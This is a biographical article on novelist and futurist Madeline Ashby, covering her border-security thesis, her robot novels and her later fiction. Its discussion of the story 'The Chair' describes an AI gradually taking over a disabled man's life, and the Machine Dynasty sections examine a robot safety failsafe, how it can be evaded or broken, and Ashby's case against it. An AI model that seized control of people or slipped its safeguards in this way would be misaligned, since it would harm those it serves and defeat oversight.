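# Madeline Ashby: science fiction novelist and strategic foresight consultant

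## Education and first stories, 2005 to 2011

Madeline Ashby (born 1983) is a science fiction novelist and consulting futurist in Toronto. She wrote *Company Town* and the Machine Dynasty novels, which are about humanoid robots. Since 2011, companies and public bodies have also paid her to help them think about the future, and much of the work they buy is fiction.

Ashby consults in strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to help an organisation decide what to do now. One of its main tools is the scenario, a description of one possible future that planners use to test their plans and assumptions. A port authority might write one scenario in which its traffic doubles and another in which a rival harbour takes half of it, then ask which of its building projects make sense in both. Forecasters, by contrast, try to predict which future will arrive. "I don't predict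 the future," Ashby writes on her website. She describes her work as helping clients see several scenarios and judge how ready they are for each.

### From Seattle to a Toronto workshop

Ashby grew up in Washington State and graduated in 2005 from Seattle University, a Jesuit institution, with departmental honours in history and English. She told *Locus* for its 2020 profile, *Madeline Ashby*, that her grade nine history teacher had asked the class for a story using everything they had learned about ancient civilisations. Most students handed in five or ten pages, but she handed in about 35. The teacher offered her top marks and no other homework if she wrote more of it for every unit that year and sent the result to publishers. No publisher took the book. The assignment resembled her later work for clients, which also involved putting research into memorable stories.

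Ashby decided at university to write science fiction. She was working on an honours project about the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin when she heard Le Guin read in Seattle, as she recalled in the *PSTD Interview* with the dark fiction magazine *Postscripts to Darkness*.

In January 2006 Ashby tried to move to Canada, and a border officer at the Lansdowne crossing in Ontario turned her back. He had her sign a form, then told her that signing it declared an intention to immigrate, so he could not admit her. On 1 February another officer questioned her for more than an hour at Vancouver airport. She later made these two interviews the starting point of her graduate research. Once in Toronto she had no work or study visa, and writing was one of the few things she could legally do.

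A Toronto bookseller pointed Ashby towards the Cecil Street Irregulars, a workshop for genre writers. The writer Judith Merril founded it, according to the Canadian books website 49th Shelf. The members did not know Ashby and made her audition with a story. They followed the Milford model, in which the author listens in silence while everyone else critiques the manuscript, and replies only at the end. Ashby told *Locus* that nothing trains a student better for a thesis defence.

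### Two master's degrees

Ashby has two graduate degrees, which profiles often conflate. The first is an M.A. in Interdisciplinary Studies from York University in Toronto, with a focus on Japanese animation, cyborg theory and fan cultures. (49th Shelf calls it a master's "in Manga and Anime", which describes part of her subject but isn't the name of the degree.) The second is a Master of Design in Strategic Foresight and Innovation from OCAD University, Toronto's art and design university, where she graduated in 2011 with the programme's first cohort.

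*Ownership, authority, and the body* (Ashby, 2008), an article from her York years, gives a good idea of what the first one involved. It combines cyborg theory, which uses the part-organic, part-mechanical being to think about identity and power, with the study of fan cultures, whose members write and draw their own versions of published works. Novelists such as Robin Hobb and Lee Goldberg had attacked fan fiction as a theft of their characters, sometimes in the language of physical assault. Ashby compared that complaint with three Japanese animated works in which somebody else controls a woman's body. The government agent in *Ghost in the Shell* will lose her artificial body and the memories in it if she resigns. Rei, a pilot in *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, is a clone whose commander can replace her when she dies. The schoolgirl in *Serial Experiments: Lain* discovers other versions of herself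 at large in a virtual world.

Ashby argued that all three women win the right to copy themselves by giving up or transforming the bodies they started with. She saw fan writers similarly, as people who copy and alter work that legally belongs to another author. But she acknowledged that success as a fan doesn't provide food or clothing, and that fans remain subject to the politics of their actual bodies. In her novels, she returned to the question of who owns a manufactured body and whether it may reproduce without permission.

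### First sales and "The Chair"

Ashby made her first sale in 2007, when the writer Cory Doctorow bought "In Which Joe and Laurie Save Rock n' Roll" for *Tesseracts Eleven* (2007), an anthology of Canadian speculative fiction. The story opens the book, and the following year it received an honourable mention in Gardner Dozois's annual *Year's Best Science Fiction*, as Ashby (2008) reported in *Honourable Mention*. More stories followed in small venues, including the webzine *Flurb*, the environmental site WorldChanging Canada and the fiction podcast *Escape Pod*.

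"The Chair" appeared in 2009 in "Futures", the fiction page of *Nature*. Some biographies give this as her first sale and others give the 2007 story. *Locus* reconciles the two by calling "The Chair" her first *professional* sale. Eligibility for the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer begins with a writer's first professional publication, and Ashby later withdrew from a nomination for the award for this reason.

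The idea for "The Chair" began as a remark on the telephone. In *"The Chair" is (a)live! (And in NATURE!)*, a post on her blog, Ashby recalled dismissing it as a trite one-liner until the friend she was talking to insisted that she could do it in a thousand words. The main character is a severely disabled physicist, "definitely not Stephen Hawking," she told *Locus*, whose chair and other assistive devices contain an AI. The AI gradually takes over his existence. He persuades a space agency to send him off the planet, but both the persuasion and the wish to travel come entirely from the AI.

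In a passage that Ashby quoted in *"The Chair" is now publicly available*, the physicist's most recent wife cared so much about the politics of accessibility that she signed over "unprecedented amounts of control" to the chair, believing this would give her husband some autonomy. The chair always speaks for him, but its tender words to her are its own. It encourages her to go, and by the time she leaves she no longer cares whether she is hearing the man or the machine. The AI gains its power through the consent of someone who means well, without any hacking or hostile orders. In 2009 Ashby described the piece as a story about furniture that really loves a brilliant physicist, while her summary for *Locus* eleven years later was about a takeover. The story is unpleasant largely because both descriptions fit.

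### Foresight at OCAD University

Ashby came to foresight through fiction. Karl Schroeder, a science fiction writer and fellow member of the Cecil Street workshop, suggested that she take the OCAD degree. As a student she worked on foresight projects for the broadcaster Corus Entertainment and the Toronto International Film Festival, and on 2020 Media Futures, a study of the possibilities for Canadian media in the twenty-first century. Ashby says that her fan studies degree was extremely helpful in this work, probably because her clients made or showed things that have fans.

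For her major research project, the programme's final paper, Ashby returned to the subject of customs. *Loss Prevention: Customer Service as Border Security* (Ashby, 2011) argued that better service at a border crossing makes the border more secure. "Loss prevention" is a retail term for stopping theft, and Ashby based her comparison on shops, where an attentive clerk who talks to customers also notices the shoplifter.

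She began by calling border security a "wicked problem". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the phrase in 1973 for social problems that have no definitive formulation, no point at which the work is done and no room for trial and error. Her main example was a 1995 American policy that placed checkpoints so that only the harshest desert along the Mexican border was unguarded. Apprehensions fell by almost 44%, and significantly more migrants died. The Border Patrol's budget and staff later roughly tripled, but the deaths continued. She concluded that governments had spent heavily on cameras, stun guns and biometric passports but had hardly looked at how officers and travellers treat each other.

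In her account, travellers and officers are caught in a loop. Travellers arrive afraid or distrustful, grow frustrated and show it. Officers respond with force, and stories about that force frighten the next travellers. She traced part of the loop to the setting, using management research by Siehl and colleagues on how much psychological involvement different services need. Doctors and lawyers need a lot, so they make eye contact and work in close, comfortable rooms where people will disclose things, while fast-food counters need very little. A customs officer has to find out whether a stranger is telling the truth, which is somewhat like a doctor's task, but in a setting more like a fast-food counter.

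The evidence that friendliness catches smugglers is weaker than this diagnosis. Ashby pointed to Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, which had suffered no major security losses since 2002 and whose staff study and question travellers at several points. But the airport also has armed doormen, luggage scanners and blastproof rooms, so its record doesn't show how much the questioning contributes. Ashby also reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier and others doubted the method would scale up, because Ben Gurion is only about as big as a regional American airport, and that civil liberties critics found it invasive. She added that even friends can misread each other's emotions.

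Ashby turned the argument into proposals using a framework from the designer Dan Saffer, who treats a service as a series of contacts between provider and customer. A designer can change each contact by changing the people, objects, processes or environment involved. Ashby considered all four for an airport customs hall, then wrote a short story, "Welcome to the Jungle", in which her proposed changes are already in place.

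| Element | Customs in 2011 | Changes in the story |
|---|---|---|
| People | Border officers, guards, airport staff, travellers | New training in communication and investigation, with corporate consultants |
| Objects | Scanners, passports, paper forms, weapons | Augmented-reality glasses for officers; "smart walls" that read fingerprints |
| Processes | Filling in a form, queuing, answering questions, collecting baggage | Forms on aircraft seat-back screens; access to airlines' records of flagged passengers; audits with paid actors |
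| Environments | Fluorescent light, posters in English and French | Softer light, interactive signs in more languages, family queues, constant audio recording |

The story follows Brandy Schumacher, a shy officer at Toronto's Pearson airport. A Disney consultant, an improv troupe and a relationship counsellor have taught her to be warm on duty and to notice how people respond. Jorge Rivera comes to her desk with a carved walking stick and a plan to go hiking. He smuggles rare animals, and he is good at it because he takes beta-blockers for a heart condition, so he never looks nervous. His medical bracelet also broadcasts the condition to security staff, who tend to leave him alone.

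Brandy's glasses mark a traveler yellow, for caution, and she chats with him about hiking boots and black flies while his file loads. It records an old attempt to bribe an airline clerk and a pattern of flying in with heavy bags and home with light ones. He says he is staying downtown, but the smart walls, which look like tourist advertising, have recorded his fingerprints all over a map of suburban Markham. It bothers her most that nothing she says changes his mood. She sends him to secondary inspection, where her colleagues find spiders, snakes and a drugged clouded leopard kitten.

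Ashby chose animal smuggling partly because it is a relatively non-partisan crime, so readers could think about the method without first arguing about immigration or drugs. Unlike a list of recommendations, the story shows all the proposals operating at once, on one officer, in a few minutes, against an opponent who has adapted to the system. It also shows that a minor personnel rule could cancel out both the training and the technology, a problem that appears nowhere in the table. Officers in this future may make one unjustified stop a month before they have to explain themselves, and Brandy has used hers, so she nearly lets Rivera through.

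The story is a limited test of the policy because Ashby decided in advance that Rivera was guilty. An innocent hiker on the same medication would have been just as calm, and he might have touched the map of Markham out of boredom, which the walls are supposedly there to relieve. The story includes no such traveller, so it can't show how often Brandy's instinct would be wrong.

Ashby acknowledged other weaknesses. Her solutions depend on the public being comfortable with invisible surveillance, and she called them as wicked as the problem they address. Many would not work at a drive-through land crossing. She also had little research on the officers' side. When she asked how the Canada Border Services Agency trains its staff, a communications officer referred her to the contact form on its website. She relied on published work, an adviser who had built virtual-world training for border officers,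 and a weekly design studio about divided cities. She wrote that anyone serious about changing the system should work in a team, for years, at several airports and land crossings.

She listed some changes that an agency could start the next day without special technology, including a separate queue for families, officers who walk the line and help with forms, and "chatty" recruits hired from customer service instead of law enforcement.

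Ashby modeled the fiction in *Loss Prevention* on the science fiction prototypes of Intel futurist Brian David Johnson. She was already under contract to write another report on borders for him. The publisher Angry Robot bought her first novel, *vN*, in June 2011, and she told *Locus* that she turned in the contract and her thesis at about the same time.

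## The Machine Dynasty novels and their failsafe, 2009 to 2020

Ashby first pitched *vN* to Angry Robot in 2009 at the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, in Montreal. She was 26, hadn't finished the novel and had no one-line summary, so she talked for half an hour at a very loud party. "I was terrible at the pitch," she told Locus. But Angry Robot was an emerging publisher, and her novel was about an angry robot. The company expressed interest in December 2010 and bought the book six months later. Ashby then cut a good deal of it and wrote new material. Angry Robot took two books at first and later wanted a third.

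*vN* came out in July 2012 and *iD* in 2013. Ashby finished the third novel, *reV*, in Geneva in 2019. The publisher's listing, Penguin's *ReV* (2020), gives its release date as 14 July 2020, and an omnibus of all three novels followed that August.

The first book grew out of a short story about a man who discovers that his wife and daughter are machines. Ashby told *Postscripts to Darkness* that she decided this was a *Twilight Zone* plot and that the interesting story was about robots dealing with other robots. She kept the family and made the man's chapter a prologue.

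### One family, three books

The robots are called vN, after the mathematician von Neumann, who developed a theory of self-replicating machines. They eat metals and electronic parts. A vN that eats enough grows a small copy of itself inside its body, a process the characters call iterating. Robots that share a design belong to the same clade.

Amy Peterson, the heroine of *vN*, is five. Her human father and vN mother keep her hungry so that she will grow at a human pace. When her grandmother Portia comes to her kindergarten graduation, kills a boy and attacks her mother, Amy eats Portia. This gives Amy an adult body but leaves Portia on a partition of her memory, where she insults Amy and sometimes takes control of her limbs. Amy goes on the run with Javier, a vN from a clade designed for forestry, and looks for a way to reach her imprisoned mother. She finally shuts Portia out with the combined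 processing power of a mass of vN living under the sea.

*iD* follows Javier, who lives with Amy on an artificial archipelago she raised from that mass. Something he does there has devastating consequences for her, and he sets off for Mecha, a robot city in Nagasaki harbour, to redeem himself.

By the start of *reV*, the family is living in Mecha, and Portia has spread through the internet, where she can kill more people than she could with one body. Governments turn to Jonah LeMarque, the jailed preacher behind the vN, because he supposedly left a secret plan for disposing of them. Amy hopes to settle her people on Mars before Portia and the humans go to war.

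Ashby had in mind the Japanese animation she studied for her York degree when she wrote the fight scenes, and told Odo (2012), in *Interview with Madeline Ashby*, that she wanted "savagery and brutality". She has had to explain the robot girl who eats her grandmother to conference audiences, radio producers and future in-laws. She wrote in *My Favorite Bit* that her favourite version of the conversation takes place at customs, because nobody would make that up as a cover story.

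### What sets off the failsafe

LeMarque's church, New Eden Ministries, paid for the vN with its members' tithes. The members expected the Rapture to take the saved to heaven and wanted to leave helpers for the sinners who remained. LeMarque had once worked in technology, and his old contacts did most of the work on the failsafe, the built-in mechanism that stops vN from harming humans or tolerating harm to them.

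Descriptions of the failsafe differ. According to Glenn (2022) in *Hadron Age SF (47)*, robots black out when they see a human in pain. The critic James Davis Nicoll writes in *Runaway Robot* that they self-destruct. Salon Futura's review of the third book, *Rev*, describes a duty to help anyone who is being hurt. These accounts are largely compatible, since each describes one part of the same process in Ashby's fiction.

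*The Education of Junior Number 12* (Ashby, 2011), a short story on the publisher's website, shows most clearly how the failsafe works. Javier is sitting in a tree in a park with his son, who is a few days old, when three girls begin bullying a smaller one. He covers the boy's eyes and shuts his own, but he can still hear crying, and he feels sick. His son begins to stutter. If Javier does nothing, the failsafe will start to corrupt their memories and then kill them both. He jumps down and stops the fight. He stutters through his first question to the girls but then speaks normally, because intervening is the cure. He later tells his son that the failsafe is like an allergy to human suffering.

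The sight of a person who has cut himself can also leave a vN robot catatonic, sometimes permanently, as Cory Doctorow explained in his review for Boing Boing (2012). The characters call this state bluescreening.

Javier teaches his son what doesn't trigger the failsafe. Tears alone don't, so the boy is free to make the bullies cry. Cartoon violence and violence against other vN don't trigger it either. Robots can usually tell that filmed violence isn't real, but Javier advises against taking the risk.

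In the chapters of *iD* that Ashby released before publication, the failsafe's trigger depends on what the robot believes. Amy is about to haul a strange submarine to the surface, and Javier starts to stutter at the thought that the pressure change could kill a crew. She kisses him and says the vessel is probably automated, though she has just admitted she isn't sure, and the failsafe subsides. The submarine carries robot bodies that humans operate from a distance. One of them melts on the beach while its operator screams through it, and Javier feels only the first pangs of empathy. He knows a human is suffering somewhere, but he is looking at a machine. Anyone who could hide an injury from a vN, or explain it away, could get around the safeguard.

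### Love as a safety feature

The narrator of *iD* says of Javier that the failsafe "guaranteed his affection for and protection of humans". His pleasure in sex depends on signs of the other person's pleasure, such as a blush or an indrawn breath. He tells one lover that he loves all humans equally because his programming gives them priority. The attachment extends to Amy, who grew up among humans and has enough of their habits to fool the part of him that recognises humans.

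Amy gives a different account in a chapter of the first novel, *vN (Excerpt)* (Ashby, 2012). When her employer tells her that vN can't help loving humans, she privately thinks this is silly and answers that the failsafe "just makes us sick". But her account is unreliable because her own failsafe doesn't work. By *iD* she has understood this, and she tells Javier that without a failsafe she doesn't like humans in that way. io9's review, *The Most Messed Up Book About Robot Consciousness Ever*, describes the same shift within the first book, where the failsafe looks at first like a malfunction at the sight of injury and later like unrequited love.

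Ashby is vaguer about obedience. Nicoll writes that vN must comply with human demands, and the narrator of *iD* says that Javier's clients knew he couldn't say no. Yet in the short story he argues with the woman he lives with, mocks her and shows his son films she disapproves of. Reviewing *vN* for Strange Horizons, Marina Berlin complained that Ashby never explains how a horror of human suffering turns into a tendency to obey.

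### How the safeguard broke

Portia's clade began as nurses. Nurses have to give injections and set broken bones, which hurt, so the designers gave these robots special programming, which Salon Futura's reviewer says Portia worked out how to subvert. The narrator of *iD* says instead that human hackers broke the failsafe in some of the nursing robots, who escaped to the American desert with Portia as their leader. She tried to cultivate the fault by copying herself repeatedly. Only one copy, Charlotte, met her standard, and Charlotte fled when she realised that Portia had killed the others. Charlotte settled in Oakland with a human man who knew nothing of her past, and iterated once more, producing Amy.

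Nicoll infers that a fault in one robot could appear in every member of its clade, because copies share their parent's design and essential programming. The authorities in *vN* reason the same way and round up every robot with Portia's face. A guard says they all have to go in for research because "we don't know what caused the failsafe to break."

Portia bred and culled iterations, which suggests that copying alone did not reliably pass on the broken failsafe. Iterations vary, as Doctorow noted, and she used that variation to select what she wanted. Copying made it possible for one robot's fault to spread to a whole line of robots, but it also took a robot with a motive and plenty of time.

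The round-up also raises the problem of how to tell a safe robot from a dangerous one. When the guard comes for Amy at the restaurant where she is waiting tables, she offers to go with him because it would be safer for everybody. Her employer takes this as proof that her failsafe is working, since a faulty robot would have run. Most robots of Portia's model are walking into the trucks by themselves. But Amy is the robot the round-up is meant to find. She offers to go because she is considerate and wants to get to her mother, which looks from the outside exactly like a working failsafe.

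In the third book the failsafe breaks down far beyond Portia's family, though accounts of the cause vary. Library Journal's *reV* attributes the first outbreak to contaminated food. Salon Futura's reviewer attributes the breakdown to a patch that Amy has begun to distribute, while Ashby's website says that Portia finally achieves her aim of freeing the vN. The outbreak begins at Hammerburg, a horror theme park where guests pay to seduce, stake or burn robots playing vampires and witches, which gives these robots more reason than most to use their freedom violently.

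### Ashby's case against the failsafe

Ashby told Postscripts to Darkness that she thought a lot about Isaac Asimov while writing, and about "the total absurdity of the Three Laws". Asimov's laws require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. She called his stories about the laws riddles, or "programming story problems", and said she never connected with them emotionally. In *vN*, the truck that collects Portia's model has the name Isaac's Electronics on it.

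Asimov typically wrote about why a robot that must obey the laws is behaving strangely, while Ashby writes about what it is like to be that robot when the people around it are cruel. "The failsafe became a way to talk about free will and consent," she told the podcast host Rob Wolf in *Madeline Ashby, "ReV"*.

In "The Education of Junior Number 12", Brigid, a divorced mother, takes Javier and his son into her house. She slaps Javier when he annoys her, and he wonders how it would feel to be able to defend himself. Eventually she tires of the boy and lets a stranger from a car park take him away. Javier realises what she has done but cannot hurt her. Human parents have rage and adrenaline for such moments: "They were built to protect their own, and he was not." Berlin describes a similar episode from Javier's past in *vN*, in which a lover sells one of his children to a paedophile and he can't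 stop loving her.

Amy meets such a man at the restaurant, a friendly customer celebrating a birthday with two child vN. She takes them for a family like her own until he openly tells her that he abuses robots so that he won't hurt human children. He is a member of New Eden. The church's safeguard protects people so thoroughly that it leaves the robots defenseless against anyone who wants to harm them.

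Berlin thought *vN* raised the question of whether robots like Javier can consent to anything but left it unexplored. *iD* addresses it directly. Amy won't sleep with Javier "because you can't choose", and he has no answer. Ashby thinks nobody chooses whom they love but people can choose how to deal with it, a choice Javier doesn't have. He is "trapped in this loop of toxic relationships", she said, and the second novel is about his learning to see them for what they are.

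For these robots, freedom doesn't mean becoming human. Ashby wrote in *My Favorite Bit* that they "already consider themselves to be complete people" and have no wish to imitate animals. Glenn quotes her as saying she had wanted a story in which Pinocchio finds out that being a real boy isn't so special.

That remark also shows that the argument against the failsafe assumes the vN are people. Ashby presents them as people by telling most of the story from their point of view, but she leaves some doubts. Javier feels no physical pain and experiences fear as a burst of calculation. The book blogger Kara, in *Review of vN*, points out that he regards his own emotions as simulated, though he says the same of human ones. Still, few readers will finish the short story believing that Brigid has lost only a piece of equipment.

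Nobody has that kind of access to a real machine. If a robot has no experiences, a device that stops it from hitting back wrongs no one and may prevent an injury. If it does, the device may do to it what the failsafe does to Javier. The novels make the second possibility vivid, but they can't show how likely it is. The failsafe's practical faults don't depend on whether the robot has experiences. A safeguard that works only when the robot recognises harm, or whose defects pass to every copy, would fail in an unfeeling machine too.

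Ashby also makes it look dangerous to do without a safeguard. Portia kills a child within moments of arriving at the school, and later threatens to turn the restaurant into a slaughterhouse if Amy gives herself up. Even Amy, who means well, becomes frightening. She surrounds part of her island with a mist that she can set alight. She says the fire would destroy anything organic, but the vN children who play there would feel nothing and grow back their burnt skin. When armed robots land from the submarine, she ends the fight with an electromagnetic pulse that knocks out everyone on the beach, including Javier and his sons. Javier is furious that she worries about his consent to sex but not about his consent to being switched off.

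Javier still asks her to remove his failsafe, so that he can choose her "all over again, free and clear". She has the power to do it but refuses, partly out of jealousy, because remaking him would show her all his memories, including those of his former lovers.

### Reviews and honours

Reviewers of *vN* mostly admired Amy and Portia but found the world around them less convincing. Berlin called the book "dazzlingly ambitious" but couldn't see why people would build strong, intelligent robots that were guaranteed harmless and then leave most of them homeless and unemployed. Nicoll also expected the technology to have more uses. Berlin also complained that humans don't panic or round up robots after Amy's failsafe proves faulty. This is only partly fair. Humans do round up Portia's model, but they leave other vN alone without knowing what caused the fault.

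Reviewers disagreed about the ending. Eric Brown of the *Guardian* found it wonderful, in a line that Penguin Random House quotes in *The Machine Dynasty Omnibus* (2020). io9's reviewer enjoyed it as an insane thrill but found some of the earlier twists arbitrary. Kara didn't understand parts of it and wanted more tangible villains. SF Encyclopedia's *Ashby, Madeline* calls it "patchy" and says that wild plot leaps muddy the later chapters. Doctorow's review was among the warmest, and in it he disclosed that he had published Ashby's first story.

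*reV* had a similar reception. Library Journal's reviewer recommended it as a thoughtful choice for readers who like mixed genres. Salon Futura's reviewer had reservations about Amy's solution and found it hard not to feel that Portia was right about humanity. This reviewer valued the series more for its questions about how people treat other species and each other.

Locus' *2012 Kitschies Winners* (2013) lists *vN* as a finalist for the Golden Tentacle, the debut award of the Kitschies, a British prize for "progressive, intelligent, and entertaining" genre fiction. Karen Lord won with *Redemption in Indigo*. Ashby wrote in *"vN" is on the Kitschies shortlist* that she had never heard of the Kitschies before the shortlist, but she thought the description matched what she had been aiming for.

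The 2013 Campbell Award nomination went less happily. Reviewers and friends had told Ashby that *vN* made her eligible, so she wrote a profile of herself for the website Writertopia, which many voters consulted. When the organisers of that year's Worldcon told her she was a finalist, she was delighted, then began to doubt it and didn't sleep that night. Under the rules, an earlier publication could count as professional because of its payment, its print run or a decision by the award's sponsors. She had assumed that a story had to meet all three conditions, but one was enough, and "The Chair" had started her eligibility period in 2009.

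She withdrew, telling the organisers that accepting would take attention from writers with a legitimate claim. They checked her publications and agreed that she wasn't eligible. When people began recommending her again the next year, she published *Don't nominate me for the Campbell; I declined it last year*, apologising to everyone who had voted for her and pointing out that a payment of as little as $50 could start a writer's eligibility period.

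## Novels with Tor, short fiction and journalism, 2014 to 2025

In the seven years between the second and third Machine Dynasty novels, Ashby began publishing with Tor, one of the largest science fiction publishers. She also wrote more about people whose homes, jobs and bodies depend on technology that somebody else controls.

### *Company Town*

*Company Town* (2016) takes place in New Arcadia, a city-sized oil rig off Canada's Atlantic coast. The energy baron Zachariah Lynch more or less owns it and is using it to develop an undersea reactor. Most of the residents have edited genes or implants, and Glenn (2022) points out in *Hadron Age SF (21)* that this makes them hackable.

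The heroine, Go Jung-Hwa, known as Hwa, has no enhancements. A genetic disorder gives her seizures and a large stain on her face. PEC Library's *Booktalking Company Town by Madeline Ashby* counts her among the rig's have-nots and suggests she may be the only fully organic person in the book, while the bookselling site All Lit Up calls her one of the last. She works as a bodyguard for the sex workers' union until the Lynch family's company hires her to protect Joel, the family's youngest member.

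On the New Arcadia rig, the implants that enhance people's bodies also expose them to hackers. Hwa's unaltered body marks her as poor, but it helps her work as a bodyguard because it gives hackers nothing to attack. The robots of the earlier novels never agreed to the failsafe in their bodies, whereas the people of New Arcadia mostly chose the implants that make them vulnerable.

Ashby told Postscripts to Darkness that she tries to keep the science in her fiction at least plausible, but that she deliberately made *Company Town* weirder and more "Phildickian". She admired the novelist Philip K. Dick for seeing how strange the future could feel, and for filling it with small, petty, frightened people who made the strangeness believable.

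The novel won a Copper Cylinder Award and was a finalist for the Aurora Award, both Canadian prizes for speculative fiction. Locus reported in 2020 that a television version was in development. It is unclear whether the project went further.

### Four days on Canada Reads

The book reached its widest audience through Canada Reads, an annual contest run by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Five well-known panellists each defend a Canadian book in a series of debates, and they vote one book out at the end of each day. Panellists whose books have been voted out keep debating and voting.

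The actress Tamara Taylor was going to defend *Company Town* on Canada Reads in 2017 but withdrew because of a filming commitment. Quill and Quire's *Panellist change for Canada Reads* (2017) announced on 9 March that the opera singer Measha Brueggergosman would replace her. The debates began on 27 March.

Open Book's *CBC Canada Reads Halfway Point* (2017) recorded the early votes. On the first day, only the singer-songwriter Chantal Kreviazuk voted against *Company Town*. The other four panellists split evenly between Katherena Vermette's *The Break* and *The Right to Be Cold*, Sheila Watt-Cloutier's book about the Arctic, which Kreviazuk was defending. Kreviazuk broke the tie by removing *The Break*. On the second day, each of the four remaining books received one vote, and the comedian Candy Palmater's vote then eliminated M.G. Vassanji's *Nostalgia*. During the debates, Brueggergosman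 called Watt-Cloutier's book "a sleeping pill of a book", and Kreviazuk compared *Company Town* to the soap opera *The Young and the Restless*.

*Company Town* survived until the final day, 30 March, when it lost by four votes to one. The Canadian Press (2017) named it runner-up to André Alexis's *Fifteen Dogs*. Brueggergosman had used her last 30 seconds to argue that Alexis's book, which had already won the Giller Prize, didn't need the attention, and that Ashby was a new voice. "This isn't Canada Re-reads," she said. Ashby had published *vN* and *iD* several years earlier, though she was probably new to most people who didn't read science fiction. Open Book's *André Alexis adds CBC Canada Reads Win to the Accolades for Fifteen Dogs* mistakenly called her a debut novelist and said this was part of the appeal.

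### "Domestic Violence"

Ashby's best-known short story of these years appeared in *Slate* in 2018 and was a finalist for the Sunburst Award, another Canadian prize for speculative fiction. It grew out of "Social Services", an earlier piece about a smart home that she had written for an anthology from the Institute for the Future, one of her consulting clients. In *Sci-Fi Authors Charlie Jane Anders and Madeline Ashby on Imagining the Future* (2019), an online discussion, she recalled that the other stories in the anthology were all haunted house stories of some kind. This made her think about what else a smart home could do to the people in it, and abuse seemed to her the obvious answer.

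The main character, Kristen, is chief of staff at a Toronto technology start-up. When she tries to find out why her colleague Janae is late, Janae apologises that she "had some trouble getting out of the house." Janae's husband has arranged for the front door to stay locked until she does what he wants. The Quill to Live's review, *Future Tense Fiction* (2019), says that she has to solve his riddles, while *The Complicated Relationship Between Abuse and Tech*, a response to the story by a lawyer at the National Network to End Domestic Violence, says that she has to do the chicken dance.

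The lawyer's response explains how the door serves the husband. It makes Janae miss work and lose concentration when she gets there. As her job becomes less secure, she grows more isolated and relies on him more. She also has to humiliate herself by doing a silly children's dance to go in or out. He can do all this without saying a word or leaving a bruise. The lawyer had represented survivors for more than a decade and had found that they were much more likely to get help for physical assaults than for stalking, surveillance or harassment, although many felt that the latter did more harm.

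The smart lock is letting its owner decide when the door opens, as it is supposed to, so nobody has to break into the system for this to happen. The lawyer argued that designers should consider how an abusive partner might use a product. That is harder than keeping out burglars, because Janae's husband lives in the home and may well have set up the account.

The lawyer also found some hope in the story, because Kristen uses technology to take revenge on violent people, and victims can often get the same tools as their abusers. That reading seems too hopeful for someone in Janae's position. She and her husband both use the door, but only he decides what opens it, and Kristen, who strikes back, is a colleague who doesn't live in the house.

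Ashby pointed out in *New fiction* that, three months after the story came out, the *New York Times* reported on real abusers using smart home devices in this way. The lawyer's organisation was already receiving constant calls about similar surveillance and digital control, so the story was not strictly a prediction. Ashby had taken a problem that specialists knew about and put it into a scene that anyone could understand.

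Ashby returned to robots in a second story from 2018, "Tierra y Libertad". The harvesting machines on a California pistachio farm of almost a hundred thousand acres have been idle for weeks, and a UN agency sends an investigator named Dash to find out whether their strike is a sign of an emerging artificial intelligence. MIT Technology Review published the opening that June as *Tierra y libertad* (2018). In it, the farmer mainly wants the machines back at work before toxic mould spoils the crop. Ashby liked Dash and wanted to write more about her.

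Ashby and the horror writer David Nickle edited *Licence Expired: The Unauthorized James Bond* (2015), an anthology that was an Aurora Award finalist. In 2019 she helped write *Orphan Black: The Next Chapter*, a serial that continued the television series about clones.

### *Glass Houses*

In Ashby's novel *Glass Houses*, which Tor published in August 2024, an automated house traps a whole technology company inside. Her story "Domestic Violence" never shows the people who designed Janae's house.

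The company is Wuv, a Toronto start-up in affective computing, which is technology that detects or responds to human emotion. Cory Doctorow explained in Pluralistic's *Madeline Ashby's 'Glass Houses'* that Wuv's product tells users what the people around them really feel, using signs those people can't suppress in their bodies, voices and gadgets. Wuv then turns the readings into a currency. Library Journal's *Glass Houses* calls this an "emotion-mapping currency algorithm", and Kara.Reviews' *Review of Glass Houses* adds that it runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger like Bitcoin's. The reviewer for Reactor thought it an absolutely terrible business idea, but found that Ashby gave just enough detail to make it plausible.

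Wuv's founder, Sumter Williams, is a boyish billionaire who wants to make babies on Mars. He calls himself an "affective altruist", a pun on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Kara and Library Journal's reviewer both found him a recognisable type but not a caricature of any one real billionaire.

Kristen Howard is Sumter's "chief emotional manager". Doctorow translates this as chief of staff and says that the only emotions she manages are Sumter's. She also gives keynote speeches and helps him win over investors. Wuv claims that software can read people's feelings, but it needs a woman to do this for the man in charge. Ashby hints early on that Kristen has plans of her own.

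When Kristen was a child, her parents livestreamed her life and let the audience vote on whether she could have dessert, what she wore to school and how her mother cut her hair. Her father mined cryptocurrency at home. When the price rose sharply, his computers overheated and caught fire, and the smart home didn't warn him in time. The fire killed both parents and left Kristen badly scarred. Sumter hired her partly because he too had lost his parents young and grown up in public, though with a billionaire's money.

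As the novel opens, another company has bought Wuv, making the founding team millionaires. The self-flying plane taking them to their celebration crashes on an island, and ten of them survive, including only three women. They find a huge house of black glass but can't get in until a door simply opens. The house has plenty of food but no connection to the outside world. Nothing in it has a brand name, and Kristen can't turn on the taps. People begin to die or disappear. Ashby alternates these chapters with others about Kristen's life and how Wuv became successful.

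Doctorow describes the house as harder to leave than to enter, which was also Janae's problem. Sumter and his colleagues are trapped this time. They are used to building systems that other people have to live with, and now they are subject to one whose owner they can't identify, on terms they didn't set. Kristen has much more experience of this than they do.

In the flashbacks, Kristen is under another kind of control. Christian conservatives have gradually taken power in the United States, and many technology companies have moved to Canada. On business trips, Kristen and Sumter face rules about whether a woman may enter the country with a man who isn't her husband or relative. Ashby had written her graduate research paper on how border officers treat travellers, and here border rules again determine what kind of working life a person can have.

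Kristen Howard has the same first name as the heroine of "Domestic Violence" and roughly the same job in the same city. The architecture podcast Unfrozen listed the story among the topics of its interview with Ashby about the novel, along with Michael Mann's films and *The Old Dark House*, a 1932 film about stranded travellers. The two Kristens may be the same woman, though Ashby doesn't seem to have said so.

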